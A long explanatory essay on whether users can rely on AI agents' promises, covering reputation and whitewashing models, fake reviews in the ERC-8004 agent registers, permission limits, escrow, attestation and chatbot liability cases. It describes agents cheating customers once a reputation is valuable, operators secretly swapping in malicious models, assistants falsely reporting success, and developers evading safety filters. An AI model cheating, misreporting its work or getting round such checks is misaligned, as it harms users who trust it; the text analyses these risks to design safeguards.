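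The remaining option is to make it unpleasant to be new. Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it because they will be veterans later. Let q be the chance that a veteran cheats a newcomer. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 today. With probability 1 − α the cheat is still playing in the next round, and then gets a newcomer's payoff, which is lower than a veteran's by q(2 − α). In a large group where mistakes are rare, cheating doesn't pay as long as

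(1 − α) × q × (2 − α) ≥ 1

If 10% of the players leave each round, q has to be at least 58%. With newcomers treated this way, the group earns about 5% less than it would under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does substantially better. Honest newcomers are penalised too, because nobody can tell them from cheats who have come back.

In practice, newcomers face milder disadvantages. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who sent goods to established buyers at once but waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear. Similarly, users might give a new AI agent only small jobs, or pay only after checking the result. It is sensible for a user to refuse an unknown agent access to a mailbox on the first day, even though the agent may be reliable.

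Charging for each new name would also discourage whitewashing, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat would keep out honest people with less money. Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity and certifies one pseudonym per community, using a cryptographic method that prevents it from learning which pseudonym it has certified. This suits people better than AI agents, because one company may have good reasons to run thousands of agents. The identifier would therefore have to belong to the company.

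### Cashing in a good name

A good reputation gives an agent something to lose, but it also leads customers to trust the agent with more money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the choice between preserving a reputation and exploiting it.

An agent's reputation in this model has a level F, which is how good its ratings are, and a maturity M, which is how much evidence supports them. Both lie between 0 and 1, and together they determine v, the amount of business the agent attracts. Gatta and colleagues use v = √(F × M) in their simulations. An agent with F = 0.9 attracts 0.85 units of business if its record is long (M = 0.81) but only 0.19 if it is short (M = 0.04).

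In each period the agent can work honestly and earn a fee f on every dollar of business. Its other option is to cheat, which means taking a larger share θ of the money that customers have entrusted to it. Cheating destroys its reputation, so it pays a restart cost κ and begins again with little business, v₀. With δ as the discount factor, and assuming that reputations otherwise change very slowly, the two choices are worth

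honest: fv / (1 − δ)

cheat: θv − κ + δR

where R is the value of owning the new identity. The agent can use that identity honestly or cheat with it too, so R is the larger of fv₀/(1 − δ) and (θv₀ − κ)/(1 − δ).

In an invented example, customers send a booking agent $1,000 a month to pay for hotels, and the agent keeps 10% as its fee. If it cheats, it steals 60% of one month's money before the banks stop it. Customers would send it only $100 a month under a new identity. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, honest work under its current identity is worth 0.10 × $1,000 / (1 − 0.9) = $1,000.

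If a new identity costs $50, cheating is worth $600 − $50 + $90 = $640, where the $90 is the future value of the new identity. Staying honest is worth more. If a new identity costs only $5, the agent can cheat again every month with a new one and clear $55 each time, which is worth $495 today. Cheating is then worth $600 − $5 + $495 = $1,090, more than staying honest. Cheating becomes the better choice once the cost of a new identity falls below $14.

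| Fee | Restart cost | Monthly business | Value of honesty | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $640 |
| 10% | $5 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,090 |
| 5% | $100 | $400 | $200 | $185 |
| 5% | $100 | $1,000 | $500 | $545 |

The last two rows show how a better reputation can increase the temptation. The fee is now 5% and a restart costs $100. With $400 of business a month the agent prefers honesty, but with $1,000 it prefers to cheat. Each extra dollar of monthly business adds θ = $0.60 to what the agent can steal, but only f/(1 − δ) = $0.50 to the value of its future fees. In general, a better reputation makes cheating more attractive when

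θ > f / (1 − δ)

With a 10% fee, the extra dollar adds $1 to the value of honesty, so a growing reputation makes the agent safer. Users therefore have the most reason to be careful with a popular agent that earns very low fees on large sums, particularly if its owner may not plan to stay in business for long.

Cheating generally benefits an agent in more situations if it can keep its old name and part of its reputation than if it has to start afresh. Among agents that always stay honest, those with higher ratings put less effort into quality because they have less to gain from another good review, while those with longer records put in more.

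Gatta and colleagues assume that the agent calculates its profits and that the market always notices the theft. These assumptions fit an anonymous business handling other people's money much better than a well-known assistant that forgets to cancel a free trial, since the assistant gains nothing by forgetting. For a large company, which couldn't replace its name for $5, cashing in would more likely mean using its customers' trust to push bad recommendations.

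### A public register of agents

The ERC-8004 registers of AI agents are a large real-world test of reputation for agents with identities that are easy to create. They run on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are databases that many independent computers maintain together. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed the standard for these registers so that agents from different organisations could find and assess each other without an existing relationship. The registers went live in January 2026.

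The standard defines three registers. The identity register gives each agent a numbered token, which its owner can sell or give away, and a link to a file describing what the agent does. The reputation register stores each piece of feedback as a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime". The third register is for independent checks of an agent's work, but in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no working version on the three blockchains they studied up to May 2026.

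In the first draft, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback. This would have kept out strangers, but an agent planning to cheat could have refused permission to its victims. The version now in use accepts feedback on an agent from any address except those of its owner and authorised operators. An address is an account on the blockchain, so an owner can get round the rule by opening another.

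*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), with figures updated to 1 September 2026, reports 530,266 registrations in the registers across 16 blockchains and 505,567 feedback calls. Only 21,872 addresses made those calls, an average of 23 each. On BNB Chain, 108 addresses wrote 29,626 feedback entries, and on Gnosis a single address wrote all the feedback.

Having few reviewers doesn't prove fraud, because an honest testing service might rate thousands of agents. Xiong and colleagues looked more closely at the three busiest blockchains, using data up to 13 May 2026. They flagged reviewers as coordinated if the first money in their accounts came from a common source.

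| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Rated agents whose only feedback came from flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of posting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

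Shared funding is weak evidence that reviewers are connected, since unrelated people can fund their accounts from the same exchange. But the largest groups also gave long lists of agents the same scores and labels, which looks automated. The lack of evidence for any transaction matters more, because even a sincere reviewer's score is of little use if readers can't tell whether the reviewer used the agent.

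The scores are also easy to move. The register places almost no limit on the numbers people can enter, and its built-in summary is a plain average. If an agent has n ratings with average m, one new rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

changes the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that to zero. Limiting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would prevent this particular attack. But most agents have so few ratings that one extra 100 would still lift a typical agent's average to 90.

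The numbers don't all measure the same thing. Some reviewers used the field for a score out of 5 and others for a score out of 100. On Base, several hundred entries recorded revenue, with values up to about 5,000. An agent's average can therefore combine its earnings with its customers' opinions.

Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, and a cap on the influence of reviewers who share a funder. They also want each review to refer to a payment or task that others can verify. That would be the most useful change, because a fake review would then cost at least as much as a real transaction. An owner could still pay itself for fake jobs if the payments were small compared with the business a better score would bring.

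These registers are a poor guide to how well reputation could work with better rules, because little money depends on the scores so far. On Base, the typical agent whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received 70 cents. Agents with few genuine customers get few genuine reviews. The share of genuine reviews might rise if people started to use the agents for real work, but it could also fall, because fake reviews would become more profitable.

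An agent can also escape a bad record by moving to another blockchain. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would link an agent's identities on different blockchains to one central account and keep its penalties there even if the agent later cut the links. But this would not prevent whitewashing if the owner could open another central account and start with a clean record.

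### What does a good record show?

Even an accurate record describes the past behaviour of a system that may no longer exist. A customer who hires a plumber with a ten-year record of good work gets more or less the same plumber who earned it. But an AI agent's operator can replace the model overnight, rewrite the prompt or clear the memory while keeping the agent's name.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, warn that an operator could earn a high reputation with one model and then secretly switch to a malicious one. They propose tying an agent's identity to a fingerprint of the model, its measured behaviour, a cryptographic key and a responsible human.

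A signing key proves only that a message came from whoever holds the key, and the holder may have bought it. A fingerprint of the model reveals a swap, but it also changes after a harmless update, and it can't detect a new prompt or a planted memory unless it covers those too. Comparing behaviour over time can expose a clumsy replacement, but probably not one that breaks one promise in a hundred. The human behind the agent has the least to do with how it will behave tomorrow, but is the only one of these four who can suffer a loss if it behaves badly.

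A change of owner matters as much as a change of model. ERC-8004 identities are transferable, and Xiong and colleagues found one account that had passed on 6,909 of them to other addresses. This seems to have been a platform handing out identities to its users, which is harmless, but a fraudster could buy an agent with a good record in the same way. *ERC-8107*, a related Ethereum proposal based on transferable names, states that a name's new owner inherits the trust others have placed in it. Attestations that expire quickly reduce this danger, because the new owner keeps that trust only if people renew it.

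Changing an agent also leaves users with less evidence about whether it will keep its promises. Suppose an agent has kept all of its last 300 promises. By the 3/n rule of thumb, a user can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. If the operator replaced the model after the 270th promise, the new model has kept only 30, and the user can only be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 10%. The older results are still evidence about the parts that stayed the same, such as the scheduler.

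Wiping an agent's record after every update would discard evidence of its past behaviour and make a bad history easy to escape. A better approach would be to keep the whole record and date each change to the model, prompt or memory system. Readers could then give most weight to recent results and see whether the agent tends to get worse after updates.

### Whose record should it be?

A record attached to the individual agent is the most specific, but for a consumer assistant it is usually too short. Each user's assistant has its own memory and permissions, and nobody else has used it. If it makes 40 promises a year, the user would expect 0.8 failures at a 2% failure rate and 2 at a 5% rate, so a year's experience can't reliably separate the two rates. Over 10,000 promises, the expected numbers are 200 and 500, which are easy to tell apart, so users need to pool their experience.

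The model version is a natural basis for pooling users' experience, since millions of people use the same weights. Its record can help predict whether an assistant will act on a promise that is still in its context, but not whether the assistant will be running when the promise is due. In tests by Tang and colleagues, the same small models failed about three times as often without tools as with a scheduler, so a single score for the model would have misled users of both set-ups. A model version also has nothing of its own to lose from a bad record, and the company will soon replace it anyway.

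The operator decides which tools the agent has, how it stores promises and when it switches models. The operator's record therefore covers the whole product, and a bad record loses it business. An established travel company with a booking agent has good reason to protect its name. A one-person business that opened last month may have little to lose by closing and reopening under another name, much like the easily replaced identities in the model by Gatta and colleagues.

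The provider's brand is the hardest of the four to replace. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that society can hold an entity responsible only if it has a stable "address" where sanctions can reach it. The paper compares AI agents with ships, which courts can seize when the owner is out of reach. This works because ships are expensive and hard to replace. A well-known brand is also expensive and hard to replace, unlike an agent's name in a register.

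But a brand is a very imprecise measure of how reliably an agent keeps its promises. People's opinion of a large AI company depends on its chatbot, coding tools, prices and recent news, so a rise in missed reminders from 2% to 5% might not affect it at all. A brand can also cover products of very different quality, so a company's reputation for answering questions well is weak evidence that it can cancel subscriptions on time.

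For an ordinary user, the name behind a promise should be that of the provider or an established operator, because an agent or a model version has too little to lose. The evidence, however, should be about the specific task and version. On Monday, the user with the free trial would want independent figures showing what share of cancellations the assistant's current version completed on time last month, and how earlier versions did. If these figures appeared under the company's name, it couldn't escape a bad result by releasing a new version. Without them, the user can rely only on the company's general wish to protect its name, which is a fairly good reason to expect that it won't deliberately misuse the mailbox, but a weak reason to expect that the trial will be cancelled on Friday.

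## Can the agent be made unable, or too poor, to break its word?

Safeguards stronger than a company's concern for its reputation either bind an agent to a course of action or penalise it for departing from one. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian et al., 2025) draws this distinction between commitment devices. A bank, for example, can put a time lock on its vault or hold a deposit that a dishonest cashier would forfeit. The lock works whatever the cashier wants, while the deposit deters theft only if the cashier values the money and thinks the bank would notice.

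### Taking away the ability to delete

A program accesses a Gmail mailbox through permissions that the user grants and can withdraw. The table shows three of the permission levels that Google offers.

| Permission | What the assistant can do | What protects the email |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | View messages and settings | Google's servers reject any deletion |
| Modify | Read, write and send email, and move it to the trash | The user can recover email from the trash for a while |
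| Full access | All of this, and delete email permanently at once | Only the assistant's promise |

The assistant only has to read the sign-up confirmation to cancel the trial, so read-only permission is enough. Keeping the promise "I won't delete anything without asking" then no longer depends on the model. Nylas' *OAuth scopes for email explained*, a guide for developers, points out that the mail provider rejects any request outside the permissions the user granted. If an assistant with read-only permission tries to delete an email, it gets an error message and the email stays where it is. With that permission, Summer Yue's agent couldn't have trashed anything, even if it had forgotten her instruction.

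But the permission blocks only one route. If the assistant can also control a browser in which the user is signed in to Gmail, it can click the delete button there. A separate permission to change mail settings would let it create a filter that sends incoming newsletters to the trash. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, has a similar weak point. The agent can request a signature on a payment but can't produce one, as long as the surrounding software keeps the signing functions out of its reach. If the software doesn't, an attacker who takes over the agent can bypass the spending policy entirely.

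### Approval gates and spending limits

Read-only permission is stricter than the promise, because the assistant can't delete email even when the user agrees. An approval gate is closer to the promise. The assistant sends a list of messages to a separate program, which shows the list to the user and deletes only the messages the user approves. Only that program has permission to delete, so the gate still works if the assistant loses the instruction to ask first. Approval has to come from the user's own account, so a colleague who writes "go ahead" in a shared chat can't authorize a deletion.

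*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of control an oversight layer and warns that people may ignore its requests if there are too many or they are hard to understand. Suppose a user reads one request in five and approves the rest without looking. If the assistant asks before removing each of 400 newsletters and has mistaken a friend's letter for one of them, there is an 80% chance that the letter will be removed too. The assistant will have kept its promise to ask, but the promise will have given the user little protection. A single list sorted by sender would probably work better.

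*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends requiring approval for irreversible or high-value transactions. An email assistant, for example, could be allowed to move newsletters to the trash but have to ask before deleting anything permanently. The user can then undo a mistake, but only if they notice it before Gmail empties the trash. Chan and colleagues add that the ability to undo mistakes may make developers and users less careful about preventing them.

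Spending limits can also be enforced outside the model. A prepaid card with $50 on it caps the loss at $50, whereas the instruction "don't spend more than $50" relies on the model to remember and obey it. The assistant can still waste the $50. But Chan and colleagues suggest that an AI company could hesitate to let users restrict activities that earn it money, such as making purchases or viewing advertisements.

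### Why promises to act need something else

Permission to cancel a trial can't make an assistant do it, and taking away its abilities can only make the cancellation less likely. A promise to act needs a scheduler to start the assistant, retries in case the first attempt fails, and a fallback in case every attempt fails.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a lasting problem on Friday, such as a changed password. If there is no lasting problem, each attempt still fails 10% of the time for a passing reason, such as a page that doesn't load. The chance of success is

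one attempt: 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86

three attempts: 0.95 × (1 − 0.1³) ≈ 0.95

Further retries hardly help because they can't fix the password, but a fallback can help. The scheduler could message the user at 11 am if it hasn't received the streaming service's confirmation. If the user then cancels by hand 80% of the time, the total probability of cancellation rises to about 0.99. The message should come from the scheduler because an assistant that has failed may still report that it succeeded.

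Retries are safe here because cancelling twice does no harm. Retrying a payment could charge the user twice, so it requires first checking whether the earlier attempt went through.

### What strict limits cost

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents a much more general version of a limit outside the model. The agent must attach to every tool call a mathematical proof that the call stays within limits the parties have agreed. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the call only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so the checker can be small enough for outsiders to examine.

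In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may spend at most €2,000, may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel is rated 5, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. Later, a fraudulent email asks for the passport, and the agent's attempt to send it fails in the same way. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the commission or the fraud, because it checks only whether each call respects the limits.

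Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the limits hold for any agent, even a malicious one, as long as the checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the tools are correct. Their guarantee for the promise to act is weaker because it only ensures a refund. If the agent hasn't arranged the trip and the visa within 30 days, the Airlock returns the €300 that the family set aside as payment.

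Strict limits also cause trouble when circumstances change. If every hotel rated 7 or above sells out, the agent can't book a room rated 6.9, even if the family would gladly take it. If the consulate refuses the visa, the agency earns nothing, however well it did its part. The parties can write exceptions into the contract, but only for events they foresee. A read-only assistant has the same problem if the mailbox fills up while the user is on a flight, because it can't delete anything to make room.

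Kydland and Prescott's argument implies that the user would have no reason to rely on a limit that the assistant could set aside whenever that seemed best. A reasonable compromise is to let the user change the limit from a phone, through account settings the assistant can't reach. This keeps the decision with the user but doesn't help during the flight.

### Hostages, escrow and stakes

Some jobs require an ability that the agent could misuse. A booking agent has to be able to book hotels, and no permission can restrict it to the best hotel rather than the one that pays the highest commission. The user then needs a way to make it expensive for the agent to break its promise.

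In *Credible Commitments: Using Hostages to Support Exchange*, the economist Williamson (1983) describes credible commitments as reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, and threats as one side's attempts to gain an advantage. Williamson finds both mainly where someone has made a specialised investment they can't reverse, as when a business rebuilds its booking system around one supplier's agent. A hostage in this sense is something valuable that one party puts at risk to back its word, as kings once did by sending their sons to live at a rival's court.

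The usual modern hostage is a deposit. It discourages the promiser from breaking its word and can compensate the other party if it does. Offering a deposit may also suggest that a business is honest, because one that plans to cheat has more to lose by offering it. But a user who held an operator's $200 would gain by claiming that the operator had failed, so a neutral party should hold the money.

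In escrow, a third party holds the customer's payment until the promiser has done the work. A stake is the promiser's own money, which it loses if it breaks its word. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests several versions for AI agents, including a bond in computing time and a penalty that grows with the seriousness of the violation, but leaves the detailed design to later work. An operator that breaks its word may escape a bad reputation by coming back under a new name, but it still loses its stake.

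Software can make the forfeiture automatic. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a blockchain escrow standard proposed in February 2026. The client deposits the payment, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether the software pays the provider or refunds the client.

### A fee, a stake and an imperfect judge

In an earlier example, an operator could earn a $150 commission by steering a $3,000 holiday booking to the wrong hotels. Suppose the user pays a fee F of $60 into escrow and the operator adds a stake S. A judge then examines the booking. If the judge approves it, the operator receives the fee and gets its stake back; otherwise it loses both.

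Let d be the chance that the judge catches a biased booking, a the chance that the judge wrongly rejects an honest one, and g the $150 commission. Before running costs, the operator can expect to earn

honest: (1 − a)F − aS

biased: g + (1 − d)F − dS

Honesty pays at least as well if

(d − a)(F + S) ≥ g

Escrow alone isn't enough, even with a perfect judge, because the operator would give up $60 to gain $150 by breaking the promise. The stake required depends on how reliable the judge is.

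| Biased bookings caught | Honest bookings rejected | Smallest stake that works | Honest operator's expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | $111 | $56.58 |
| 65% | 5% | $190 | $47.50 |
| 50% | 20% | $440 | −$40.00 |
| 50% | 50% | None | – |

With the judge in the third row, a $440 stake would deter cheating, but an honest operator would lose money on average and turn the job down. If the judge decides by tossing a coin, no stake deters cheating, because honesty doesn't improve the operator's chances. Gatta and colleagues note the same trade-off in their model, where larger stakes discourage cheating but can make honest work more costly.

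These calculations also assume that the operator can control what its agent does. If the agent fails because of a fault that the operator can't find, the stake compensates the user but doesn't make the next booking any better.

### The user has to trust the judge

With a stake of $200, a rejection by the judge would cost the operator $260, because it would lose the fee as well as the stake. The operator could therefore justify paying the judge up to $260 for approval. If the user receives the forfeited money, they have an equally strong reason to want a rejection. Raising the stake to deter cheating also increases the incentive to corrupt the judge.

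The family in the travel example relies on a language model to rate the hotels from photos and reviews. Both sides agree on the model and its prompt when they sign the contract. The agent can't keep asking until it gets a better rating, because the model's answer is recorded and reused whenever the hotel and evidence are the same. But the contract treats this answer as the truth, so a hotel that posts misleading photos or fake reviews could still pass.

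A professional judge can also be careless. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that high-value agreements name the arbitrator and the standard of evidence in advance, and allow time to cancel. It adds that people can resolve such disputes only at human speed.

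A judge can use an independent record, such as the bank's, to check the Friday cancellation, but also has to know whether the user told the assistant on Wednesday to keep the subscription.

Some proposals would use smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that move money when certain conditions are met. Chan and colleagues consider them promising in the short term but point out that many agreements depend on facts outside the blockchain. A smart contract can't act on such a fact without a reliable digital source, and the user then has to trust whoever runs that source.

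### Do binding agreements make agents cooperate?

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared penalties and binding agreements with repeated dealings and reputation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash in four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. In a social dilemma, each player gains by letting the others down, but all do better if they cooperate. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points.

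In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other got nothing. The models could play this game once or under one of four arrangements. Under repetition, they played the same partner again. Under reputation, they met new partners and saw each one's past behaviour. Under mediation, a player could let a third party choose its move by a published rule. Under a contract, players had to transfer points to each other depending on what they did.

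The next table gives the average results over all four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After the successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
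| Reputation, partners' own records only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts worked well because they made cooperation the better choice for a selfish player. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects must give the other 2 points. A player who cooperates then gets 2 points whatever the other does, and one who defects gets 1. Neither player has to predict the other's move or remember past rounds. A mediator can achieve much the same by cooperating for both players if both delegate their moves to it, and defecting for a player who delegates alone.

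The models designed and voted on these contracts and mediators themselves. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, so a weak model could benefit from a stronger model's design. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Mediation came second because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available. This disadvantage disappeared once the better models had spread.

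Reputation did badly partly because the models didn't reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

CoopEval tested contracts under favourable conditions, because its software tracked every move and enforced every payment without error. The contracts benefited some models more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. A user whose agent negotiates with a more capable one might therefore get a binding agreement on poor terms.

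### Contracts in code and in plain language

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested different forms of contract between two copies of the same model. The players had to cross a board of coloured squares, paying for each square with a chip of its colour. One had mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, so they often needed each other's help. They could promise to pay for a partner's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep their promises. Across six models, players broke an average of 32% of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

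The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In the code version, a judge model turned the agreement into a structured list of squares and payments, and both players had to accept it. The software made each payment automatically, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero. In the plain-language version, the judge reread the negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move.

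Contracts in code raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with contracts in code, 61% with no contract and 46% with contracts in plain language.

Surprisingly, a contract could be worse than none. The judge was accurate, and both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to finish the game. But players with a plain-language contract proposed only about half as many further trades as players with a contract in code. When they turned down a trade, they cited the contract as a reason they didn't need it 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with code. Perhaps the vaguer wording made it easier to overestimate what the contract covered, much as a user told "I'll take care of it" may not set an alarm.

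This suggests showing consumers the promise as a short form that lists the account, the action, the deadline and what happens if the agent doesn't keep it. The software can enforce these terms, and the user can see what is missing from the form. Wyse and colleagues caution that contracts written in code may do less well in volatile settings, where nobody can foresee every outcome. Their game was also simple, and most of the models played each board only once with each type of contract.

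### Committing by showing the source code

A contract needs an enforcer, but two programs can in principle commit themselves without one if each can read the other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who submit programs to play the prisoner's dilemma for them. Both submit the following program:

if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect

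With the payoffs above, each player gets 2 points. If one player submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so the other program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, even though they play only once and nobody enforces anything. Tennenholtz shows that in other games, too, suitable programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to hold its payoff down.

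Comparing texts is fragile. A program with one extra space would count as different and trigger defection, even though it behaves identically. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's solutions "very brittle" and study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts.

A user can't read an AI assistant in this way. The ordinary code around the model may be readable, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, which most leading companies keep secret. Even someone who had all the weights couldn't find a line in them that makes the model keep its promises, and would have to test the model instead. Schlegel and Sun (2025) write in *Conditional Recall* that program equilibrium also runs into difficulty when someone can modify the code after inspection, which an assistant's operator can do at any time between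 Monday and Friday.

An approval gate's code is much easier to inspect. An expert could read it and confirm that it never deletes an email without approval. The user would still need evidence that the company is running that code.

### What attestation can prove

Remote attestation provides evidence that the operator is running the published code. The operator loads a program into an isolated part of a processor. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs a report containing it with a key that the operator can't use for anything else. The user, or more realistically an app acting for the user, compares the fingerprint with one calculated from the published code. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the manufacturer.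 Schlegel and Sun note that researchers have already extracted secrets from such hardware, for example by measuring how long operations take.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to show that an OpenClaw agent's replies had passed through a published safety filter. They tried altering the filter, the signed report and the reply, and the check detected every attempt. The protection made the agent about 34% slower on average, and the computer it ran on cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one.

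The proof covered the filter but not how well it worked. One of the filters that Jin and colleagues used caught only 54% of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer could study the published code to find ways round it. The language model also ran on another company's servers, so the report could show which service the program called but not which weights produced the answer. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's internal states to show that a particular model produced a given output. This would expose a secret change of model but would not stop the correct model from breaking its promises.

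A check also has to cover everything that affects the agent's behaviour. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares the model, the tools and a fingerprint of the system prompt with approved versions before an agent runs, but its simulation doesn't repeat the check for other agents that receive the request later. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits based on its authorised job. This is closer to what a user wants to know, though the evidence covers only the actions that are observed.

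Attestation is most useful alongside a published test record. If independent tests show that one version of an assistant completes 99% of cancellations, attestation can help show that Friday's task ran on that version and not a cheaper one. It can't show on Monday which version the company will run on Friday, but the user could store the streaming password in a system that releases it only to the attested version. If the company switched versions, the new one couldn't log in, and the scheduler's 11 am message would give the user an hour to cancel by hand.

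## What can a user enforce in law?

If the trial turns into a $15-a-month subscription on Friday despite the assistant's promise, the user may be able to claim the money back. Few countries have special rules for AI agents' promises, so courts apply existing law on contracts, careless statements and misleading advertising. Most of the decisions so far concern businesses whose chatbots misinformed customers. Cases where an assistant breaks a promise to its own user are harder, because that user has usually accepted the provider's terms of service.

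### The bereavement fare

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline didn't accept claims after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied well within the 90 days and got no refund.

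In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation over information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) attributes to the airline the claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but the phrase is the tribunal's own summary of what the argument implied. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that a chatbot is part of the company's website, and that customers needn't check one part of a website against another.

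Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses by. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. Damages for misrepresentation put customers where they would have been without the false statement, while damages for breach of contract put them where they would have been if the other side had kept its word. Here both measures gave about the same amount, because the tribunal treated the bereavement fare as the market value of the flights. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

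The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings don't bind other courts. The tribunal also didn't have to decide whether contract terms could defeat a claim, since Air Canada said its terms protected it but never supplied the text.

It also concerns a statement about an existing refund policy, whereas "I'll cancel it on Friday" is about the future. Misrepresentation usually requires a false statement about the present or the past, so a false "Done, I've scheduled it" fits this ground much better than a promise that the assistant later forgets. An empty commitment, made by an assistant with no scheduler, falls in between, because a lawyer could argue that the promise misrepresented the assistant's abilities. That argument seems reasonable but is untested.

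### A clinic in Germany and a wager in China

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result in May 2026, in a case about the beauty clinic Aesthetify. The clinic's chatbot had wrongly told a visitor that its two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and has published the judgment. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody had decided on the individual answers, but the court held that the answers were the clinic's own commercial conduct. After the complaint, the clinic had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter, which showed that it had enough control.

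The clinic also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and check what they say. The court replied that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic was unlikely to have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted it. The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment wasn't final in June, and the clinic could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

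In China, a user called Liang lost a case over a promise made by a general-purpose chatbot. Liang had asked it about a university, and it gave the wrong location for the main campus. When Liang objected, it answered, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan." Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reports that the chatbot also advised Liang to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

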